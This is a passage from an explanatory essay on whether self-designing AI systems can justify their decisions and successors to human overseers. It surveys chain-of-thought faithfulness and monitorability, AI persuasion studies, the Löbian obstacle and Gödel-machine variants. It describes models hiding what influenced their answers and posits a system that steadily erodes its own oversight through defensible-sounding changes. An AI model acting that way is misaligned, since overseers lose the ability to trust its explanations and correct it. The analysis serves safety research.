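| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

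The last column matters most to someone who receives an explanation. GPT-OSS-120B usually wrote about the hint while working but never mentioned it in its answer, so someone who read only the answer would not have learned what changed it. Young thinks the models suppress the information. But they may have left it out because the prompt asked them only to select an answer, not to say what had influenced them.

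The percentages depend heavily on the method. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1, between Anthropic's 39% and Young's 75%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which probably made them easier to mention. In all three experiments, though, the model often left out something that had changed its answer.

A system's capability does not seem to determine whether its explanations can be believed. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and its faithfulness. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the influence of a cue only 7% of the time, so training a model to reason can make it disclose such influences more often. Disclosure also varied with the kind of influence. The models Young tested acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but only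 36% of the time when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. People also tend to leave out motives such as a wish to be consistent when they explain themselves.

### Whether written reasoning stays informative

Taking a hint requires hardly any reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that on a hard enough task, some of the reasoning that produces the answer must appear in the chain of thought. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next piece of text. To do a longer sequence of steps, the model has to use the text as working memory.

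This makes the chain of thought better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model needs it to get the answer right. But Korbak and colleagues stress that the model may leave some relevant reasoning unwritten. They also warn that the advantage is fragile. Much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) could make the text drift from ordinary language. Rewarding the text for looking good could make it less faithful to the model's reasoning, and new designs might not need written reasoning at all.

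At the time, people could still follow most of a model's chain of thought. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a model grade chains of thought for legibility (whether a human could follow them) and coverage (whether they contained everything a human would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on both when given difficult tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought usually revealed more. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought.

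Results from later in 2026 are more worrying. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better could do more unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. A post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), gives more evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning.

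Released models show signs of this too. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which found that the model's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

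*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written steps more closely than smaller ones do. This seems to conflict with the earlier findings, but they can both be true, because a larger model might rely more on the steps it writes while needing to write fewer of them.

Training can also make written reasoning more informative. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reinforcement learning sometimes does this by itself, though the improvement often stalls or reverses during long training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for chains of thought that carried more information about the models' outputs. They tried this on three models whose written reasoning had become less revealing, and it improved in all three. So the decline partly results from how developers train and design models,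 and a self-designing AI would make those choices for its successors.

### How people respond to skilled argument

Even a faithful explanation does not help much if people would have accepted a bad one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four relevant experiments, which compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a persuader who might be a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

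The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

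The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

People seem to respond to evidence, or at least to what looks like evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and it did far worse when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned counterargument. Neither halving the length of the conversation nor warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made a detectable difference. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots were also much less persuasive without facts in experiments with voters. David Rand, one of the researchers, takes this as evidence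 against the popular theory that people ignore facts that conflict with their political identity.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasive effects. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. They also cite earlier studies in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Listeners like these are about as likely to be convinced by a false explanation as by a true one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

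The overseers would have some advantages over these participants. They could spend weeks on an explanation and look up its claims, while someone in a 14-minute chat can hardly check 37 of them. The policy proposals also had no agreed right answer, so the experiments did not measure how often AI can convince people of something false. The researchers did not randomly assign true and false claims either, so the comparison between them shows only a correlation. Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. But an approval can have permanent results even if the overseers later change their minds.

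Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in more ordinary conditions by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that most experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the large effects in experiments have not shown up in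 the real world.

This is less reassuring for overseers, because their job is to ask for a justification, read all of it and then decide, which is much closer to the open conversation than to the covert one.

Humans also couldn't rely on spotting manipulation. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a study with 10,101 participants in which Google DeepMind had its model Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people. When told to manipulate, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies. When given a hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone, it used them in 8.8%, but still shifted some people's beliefs. How often it used these tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, so an explanation free of them might still convince people for bad reasons.

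### When an unfaithful explanation is good enough

An unfaithful explanation may still give good reasons for the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that these are the reasons that matter. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one of their examples, a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason completely explains his action but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

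Babic and colleagues compare the person who assesses an AI's decision to an appeal judge. An appeal judge considers whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, without trying to find out whether, say, a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor really ruled out of sympathy for the police. They conclude that people can trust a system that is reliable and whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

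In a footnote, they allow an extreme exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. But a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion, so if only normative reasons matter, it is not obvious why the bribe should be relevant.

One answer is that appeal judges take a lot on trust. Babic and colleagues point out that an appeal court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact, including its view of which witnesses were credible. The bribe gives the appeal judge a reason to doubt those findings, however well the opinion argues from them. The overseers are in a similar position. They can count for themselves how many requests for approval humans granted in the examples the system wants to drop. But if they have to take the system's word that its successor would still ask before doing anything irreversible, the system's motives matter a great deal.

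Another answer is that good reasons often support more than one decision. If the law allowed the judge to rule either way, the bribe determined which party won. Likewise, a system might be able to defend any of ten training changes with sound reasons, and always pick the one that leaves its successor with the least supervision. Each justification would be sound, but after fifty changes the overseers would have lost most of their control without ever being given a reason for losing it.

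People can sometimes detect a misleading explanation by looking at many decisions together. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm that ranks 100 patients for organ transplants. It puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young, healthy Black patients. Tom, one of the Black patients, is ranked 57th. A hospital might be able to give Tom a plausible reason for his position, but it would struggle to justify the whole list.

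So an unfaithful explanation can be good enough for a single decision if people can check the facts it relies on and find what it omits. But it is a poor basis for predicting what the system will do next. If the system in the opening case really chose its change for speed, its next proposal might sacrifice something important for speed, and people couldn't predict that from the reasons it gave this time.

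Babic and colleagues also doubt that machines should produce the justifications. They see moral reasoning as a human task, in which people look at the results of a system's decisions and work out whether they are defensible. A system that justifies itself is more worrying, because it also chooses which facts people see.

### Checkers, rivals and predictions

The overseers could give the explanation to an independent checker. If the checker passes every good explanation and catches half of the bad ones, a pass doubles the likelihood ratio. A pass from a second such checker doubles it again if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, but a copy of the first adds nothing. Checkers don't need to be as capable as the system. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weaker model was better at monitoring a stronger one when it had more time to think, could read the chain of thought, and could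 see answers to follow-up questions. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automatic fact-checker to find the false claims their participants had missed.

Checking facts is easier than checking an argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) argues that the most important case is reasoning that contains an error but reaches the right answer. A checker that looked only at the answer would approve it. Overseers might then accept a good training change for a faulty reason, and rely on that reason again when it supports a bad change.

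A rival system could point out what an explanation omits, as in the debate protocols. Hackenburg's participants heard from only one persuader at a time, so the experiments don't show how they would have responded to an opposing AI. But if people are swayed by the number of claims, the more capable side might win even when it is wrong. A rival trained by the same company on the same data might also overlook the same things. A good track record can support trusting a system's decisions, but it doesn't show that the system's explanations are faithful.

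The most direct way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to use it to make predictions. If a consideration drove a decision, changing it should sometimes change the decision. In the hint experiments, the researchers knew that the hint mattered because adding it changed the answer. The overseers could test a system's explanations in the same way and count how often the predictions came true. They would need to understand what the explanation implies about other cases, but they wouldn't need to follow the system's reasoning. However, they could run only the tests they thought of, and a system might behave differently if it recognised a test.

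In the opening case, the system justified its change by noting that humans had granted every request in the examples it wanted to drop. The overseers could rerun the search on examples in which humans had refused a tenth of the requests. Since the search selects only for speed, it would probably choose the same change. If it did, the overseers would know that the approvals had played no part in the choice. The approvals might still be a good reason for the change, but the overseers would have to check that themselves, because the system would have proposed the change anyway.

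## How a self-designing system could justify its own successor

A self-designing AI would face a version of its overseers' problem. Before handing over to a more capable successor, it would have to decide whether the successor would do what the current AI wants, without being able to predict all of the successor's actions. It would know more about the design than any human, but it would still be less capable than the successor. It would therefore need reasons that a less capable party can assess, and humans might be able to use some of them too.

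### Approving what one cannot predict

Someone who could predict every move of a much better chess player could play those moves and be just as good. *New report* (2015), a summary of work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this to AI. A system can't predict its smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in more general terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and call reliable reasoning of this kind Vingean reflection.

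The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could justify running it without being able to justify any particular move. They didn't know which moves it would make. But as the online article *Vingean reflection* points out, they knew how it searched through possible lines of play, which gave them good grounds to expect moves that tended to win.

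A self-designing system could look for general reasons of this kind by proving things about its successor or by testing it.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which gives a score to how well things turn out. It then works as follows:

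1. It generates possible rewrites, along with attempts at proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making one of these rewrites now would lead to higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged.
3. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace even the part of the program that searches for proofs.

Carrying on unchanged includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The program doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. If a rewrite doubles the speed of the proof search and takes a moment to install, it may be easy to prove that it is worth making.

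A Gödel machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but can't prove to be improvements. A Gödel machine could also use test results, since its axioms can cover probability, but someone would first have to give it a correct mathematical model of how those results relate to future performance.

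Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove that any rewrite was an improvement. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, which causes trouble when it tries to approve a successor like itself.

### The Löbian obstacle

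Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) work through it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They consider a system, A, that takes an action only if it can prove in some theory $T$ that the action is safe, meaning at least as good as a default such as doing nothing. A aims to build B, which finds proofs much faster but follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

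1. A can read B's code and prove that B will depart from the default only when it has a proof in $T$ that its action is safe.
2. A can't foresee which actions B will take, so it can't check B's proofs in advance.
3. A therefore needs a general principle, that whenever $T$ proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. A relies only on what it can prove in $T$, so $T$ would have to prove this principle about itself.
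5. If $T$ is consistent, it can't do so unless it already proves that every action is safe.
6. So A can't approve B by this argument.

The fifth step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". For any theory $T$ that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

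For any statement $S$, if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true", then $T$ also proves $S$. For example, if $T$ proved "if $T$ proves that deleting the backups is safe, then deleting the backups is safe", $T$ would also prove that deleting the backups is safe. A theory that proved such a conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, because otherwise $\varphi$ would be true. But if $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, then adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and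 by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since assuming that $\varphi$ is false leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

The obstacle blocks only the step from "B has proved it" to "it is true". A could still prove other facts about B, for example that its code never opens a certain file, because that depends on what the code does and not on whether B's conclusions are true. The obstacle also doesn't show that B is dangerous, and B might even be a copy of A.

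Humans can take that step. Fallenstein and Soares argue briefly and informally that the design is safe, relying on their belief that what $T$ proves is true. Mathematicians hold the same belief about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, although ZFC can't prove it. So in this one respect people could justify B more easily than A could.

### A chain of three successors

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. Löb's theorem allows this because no theory in the sequence proves that all its own theorems are true.

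| System | Theory it uses | Strongest theory its successor may use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $T_3$ | $T_2$ |
| First successor | $T_2$ | $T_1$ |
| Second successor | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| Third successor | $T_0$ | none in the sequence |

The third successor may search for proofs far faster than the original did, but it can't use this argument to approve a fourth. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of a system that starts with $T_7$ and can rewrite itself only seven times, which they find unsatisfying.

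The limit might not matter much in practice, because a system that started with $T_{1000}$ and redesigned itself every month could continue for 83 years. More strangely, each generation would be able to justify less about its successors than the previous generation could, even if it was better at everything else.

### Ways round the obstacle, and a paradox

A system that trusts its successor's reasoning completely can put off a goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose that an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. Because the agent trusts its next version's reasoning, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it doesn't press it now. Every later version reasons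 identically, so the button never gets pressed. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its next version's reasoning is sound, so it presses the button.

A solution therefore has to permit enough trust to approve good successors, but not so much that the agent puts off its goal forever. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next one's conclusions are true for a restricted class of statements. The class includes "at no time does the AI destroy the world", because a computer could check each moment separately. An agent that uses this sequence can justify any number of rewrites. The restriction excludes the claim that someone will eventually press the button, because checking a finite stretch of time could never refute it.

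Other solutions use stronger assumptions. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built the principle "if it is provable, then it is true" into a working theorem prover by assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. They could extend the method to a technique called model polymorphism by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. According to the online post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, this technique and one other avoid both the obstacle and the paradox, but researchers don't regard either as fully satisfactory and haven't clearly explained why.

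Real systems rarely have proofs about the world, so a system might instead accept a successor that is probably right. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that used probabilities in place of proofs, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had more success with self-trust. Their algorithm gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. They treated these probabilities as prices for bets, and proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the algorithm comes to trust its later self: assuming it will one day give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives that statement at least about 90% now. This holds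 only in the long run, with no limit on how long that might take, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result also covers only the algorithm's own later beliefs, while a self-designing AI would have to trust a successor with a different design and let it act.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem is no obstacle to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches conditions under which some would.

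All these methods start from something the system accepts without proof: a set of axioms, the existence of a large cardinal or a starting set of probabilities. Humans who accept ZFC, or who trust the small program that checks Lean proofs, do the same. So overseers can't reasonably demand that a system justify its successor without taking anything on trust. They can ask what it takes on trust, and they may already share some of its assumptions.

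### The Darwin Gödel Machine

No one has built a practical Gödel machine. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that searching for a provably better program takes too much computing to be feasible. As an alternative, he describes a system that engineers its own replacement and tests it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. An extra tool for running tests might help a coding agent or might confuse it, and the only way to find out is to try. Their system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, and that agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version still works well enough to edit code,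 it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, while the agents improved the tools and working methods around it. One change, for example, was to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the agents had not used while developing them. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

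The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those ancestors, and the best agent would never have existed. This makes justification harder, because the reason for keeping a variant may be that it could lead to something good that nobody can yet identify. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), tries to measure this potential by judging an agent on how well its descendants perform.

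The most important successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine is probably the system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what an agent should improve next. Hyperagents can also rewrite that procedure. On a test of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, their score rose from 0 to 71%, although they started at 0 partly because their answers were in the wrong format. On designing reward functions for a simulated robot, their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

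The rewritten improvement procedure also worked on a new subject. When the researchers applied it to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, it raised the score from 0 to 62% in 50 rounds, while the original procedure produced no gain in the same number of rounds. This is a small example of a system getting better at building successors. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown that improvement speeds up over time or continues without limit, and the underlying model was again frozen.

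Tests like these measure only the abilities they cover. Yampolskiy points out that an improvement in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say whether a new version is better overall. In a mild example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents that practised only on Python tasks did slightly better in Python but worse in other languages than agents that had practised in all of them. More seriously, Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the omission worse in each generation.

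### How errors add up

Even a test that measures the right thing sometimes passes a bad successor by luck. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a change that is no improvement. If a system tests 40 such changes independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a single limit on the risk of error across the whole series of tests. If the limit is 5%, the first test is allowed an error rate of 2.5%, the next about 0.8%, the next about 0.4%, and so on. However many tests there are, these rates never add up to more than 5%.

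In one simulation, where a program repeatedly adjusted a method of numerical integration, a quick screening test let through at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The full procedure let through no harmful or useless changes in 2,000 runs, but took about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule, which allowed a 5% error rate in every test, did equally well with less work. The benefit of the extra caution depends on the task, since the quick test also let no such changes through when the answers had to be more precise.

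In a small experiment with an image classifier, the procedure accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The next change seemed to add 0.4 points during development, but the gain disappeared on a new sample of images, so the procedure rejected the change.

The drawback is that later improvements are less likely to pass. In another simulation, a test with at most 512 observations detected a modest real improvement 29% of the time at a 5% error rate, but only 5% of the time at the stricter rate for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of evidence from any single test is capped, only finitely many changes will ever pass. The chain of weaker theories ran out in a similar way. A system could avoid this limit by running larger tests as it went on.

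Two related frameworks, SEA and Safe Harness, appeared in 2026. Wu and colleagues write that SEA combines such tests with a broader agent design but does not prove that the combination is safe, and that Safe Harness has guarantees for runs of limited length.

Small losses can also add up even when every test is accurate. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical software in which this is called "bio-creep". A regulator might approve each new version because it is almost as good as the last, until the version in use is much worse than the original. In the opening case, suppose that each successor asks for approval in 99% of the situations where its predecessor would have asked. If the overseers regard a 1% drop as harmless, they will approve every generation. After fifty generations, the system will ask in only about 60% of the situations where the original would have.

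Comparing each successor with the original, and not just with its predecessor, would catch this. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring how far a system has drifted in each cycle of self-improvement, with thresholds meant to catch deviations before they compound. Such comparisons will get harder as successors begin to do things the original could not do, because there will be nothing to compare them with.

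Proof would not solve the problem either if the original goal was wrong, because successors guaranteed to keep that goal would also keep the mistake.

### What the overseers could use

The system's need for general reasons suggests an argument that it could justify at least some things to humans:

1. A system can't foresee the individual decisions of a more capable successor.
2. So if it has good grounds for approving the successor, they are general ones, such as a proof, a set of test results or a fact about how the design works.
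3. Someone less capable than the successor can assess these grounds, since the system itself has done so.
4. So human overseers could assess some of them too.

A self-designing system may have reasons for approving its successor that humans can't use. The system may be only slightly less capable than its successor, while humans are far behind both. Humans can run a mechanical proof checker and get the same result as the system, and they can repeat a test and count the results. But if the system approved a design because of how the design works, the explanation might involve concepts that its overseers had not learned.

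Still, some existing systems write reasons for their own use that people can also read. Hyperagents began keeping notes for later generations. One note recorded that accuracy in judging papers had fallen from 61% to 52% because an earlier change had gone too far and the agent was now accepting 94% of them. The next note described clearer rejection criteria as the remedy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues have published the logs, so anyone can check whether the scores fell and dispute the diagnosis.

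Like a chain of thought, these notes are better evidence than an explanation written for overseers, because the agents need them for their own work. An agent that misled its successors about what had gone wrong would probably make slower progress. This advantage is as fragile as it is for a chain of thought, and it would shrink if the agent learned that overseers were basing decisions on the notes.

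Proofs are easier to share, because overseers could run the proof checker themselves. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests requiring a proof with every self-modification, which could guarantee properties of a system even while it rewrites itself. Overseers might require, for example, a proof that the successor's software can't send an email without a recorded approval. This is a claim about conventional code, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Proving anything similar about what a neural network will do would be much harder.

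A more serious objection is that the system may have a different standard of success from its overseers, as in the opening case, where the search measured only speed. A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite will increase its utility function, which is a reason for the rewrite only if you want that function to increase. To anyone else, the proof at most explains why the machine made the change.

Overseers could still learn from such a proof what standard the system applies to its successors. They would then know what later generations will get better at, and could object before that happens. An unfaithful explanation wouldn't support that prediction.

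Overseers could also keep control of the standard for judging successors. In the experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, the agents could not change how the researchers evaluated them. Wu and colleagues make this a condition of their guarantee. A system may rewrite its model or its training procedure, but not the tests or the record of how much risk it has used up, and any change to these needs a separate justification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that fixed evaluation makes their experiments safer, but see it as a limit on self-improvement and suggest letting future agents modify it. An AI that designed itself completely would choose its own tests, and its reasons for approving a successor might be good only by a standard that no human had agreed to.

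Even such a system would have some use for tests that humans also need. It would have reason to test whether its successor behaves differently when it believes nobody is checking, since a successor that deceived its overseers might deceive its predecessor too. If the system shared a reliable test of this, the overseers could run it on both the successor and the system itself.

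## The argument that better results make explanation unnecessary

Some people think that a far more capable system would not need to justify its decisions, even if it could. Suppose the system in the opening case has advised the overseers to approve or refuse a hundred training changes, and they now know how each one turned out. The system was right 95 times, while the overseers, who wrote down their own opinions in advance, were right 80 times. When it recommends the next change, they may wonder what they would gain by asking for its reasons.

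Humans would not be foolish to defer to an AI that gets better results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most careful defence of following someone without following their reasoning. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, takes up the question of what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He calls his answer the service conception of authority, because it treats authorities as serving the people they direct. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out his two main conditions for a legitimate authority:

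- Normal justification thesis: people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- Independence condition: on the matter in question, it is more important for people to act on the right reasons than to decide for themselves.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well, and has no strong feelings about toys, does better by obeying the board than by working out her own marina policy. The rule doesn't include a reason, and she doesn't need one. But if the board told her whom to marry, the independence condition would fail, however well its matches turned out.

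Raz also holds that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons that the authority has already weighed, so the member shouldn't treat the ban as one more consideration in making up her own mind. The overseers' record shows why this makes sense, even though it can sound servile. If their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they were right in about 4 of the 5 cases where it was wrong, and wrong in about 19 of the 95 where it was right. They therefore disagreed with the system about 23 times, and it was right in about 19 of those cases. If the overseers had followed their own opinion in every disagreement, they would have been right 80 times instead of 95.

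The argument from better results can now run as follows:

1. An authority is legitimate if it meets Raz's two conditions.
2. A far more capable system would meet them on a wide range of matters.
3. An authority can meet them even if people can't follow its reasoning.
4. So on those matters, the system could rightly direct people without giving them its reasons.

The first premise is stronger than Raz's own view, since he accepts that other moral considerations can matter too. But even someone who cares only about results might want to hear the system's reasons. If hearing them had let the overseers identify the 4 cases where they were right and the system was wrong, they could have reached 99. If it had also led them to overrule the system in more than 4 of the 19 cases where it was right, they would have done better not to ask. The value of asking therefore depends on how well people can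 tell good reasons from bad ones, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they often can't.

Raz also writes that someone can be an authority only if the fact that they meet the two conditions "can be known to its subjects". Otherwise, people who obey a good authority do so by luck. This requirement causes more trouble for the argument. The overseers could defer to the system because they had checked a hundred results. If they had been unable to check them, Raz's theory would give them no grounds to defer, even if the system had been right every time.

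So on Raz's view, the system would not have to justify each decision, but people would still need evidence that following it served them. They could get that evidence from an outside assessor, as readers rely on METR, provided the assessor could judge the results.

Placani doubts that people can ever meet this requirement. One of her objections is that doing better by treating the board's rules as binding gives someone a reason to act as if the board were legitimate, but doesn't show that it is. Raz could answer that, other moral considerations aside, being legitimate just means that people do better by treating the board's rules as binding. Placani's objection about incommensurable values is harder to answer. To apply the independence condition, people have to compare the value of a better outcome with the value of deciding for themselves, and there may be no common scale for the two. A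 more capable system couldn't settle this for them unless it already had the authority to do so.

### Being right and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks arguments of this kind confuse expertise with authority, a mistake he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor who visits a friend may be correct that he eats too much butter, but that doesn't entitle her to empty his fridge.

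Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds the same distinction in a 2016 court case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, but did not let its scores determine a sentence. Researchers later found that COMPAS was no more accurate than untrained volunteers. But Rost argues that even if COMPAS had been accurate, that would not have given it the right to decide how long someone stays in prison.

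Raz can answer the fridge case, because his independence condition protects decisions that are the friend's own business. The dispute is about shared decisions, such as tax rates, where somebody has to decide for everyone. Even there, better results don't seem to be enough. A voter may be sure that a think tank would set wiser taxes than parliament, but the think tank still has no right to tax her. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

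John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it is used under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those in power must therefore offer public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens can assess. A system that was right for reasons nobody else could assess would fail this test. But Rawls's requirement applies mainly to the basic rules, so citizens could perhaps endorse a constitution that let a system make certain decisions without explaining them, just as they let central banks set interest rates. They would still need reasons to believe that the arrangement was working, which is close to what Raz requires.

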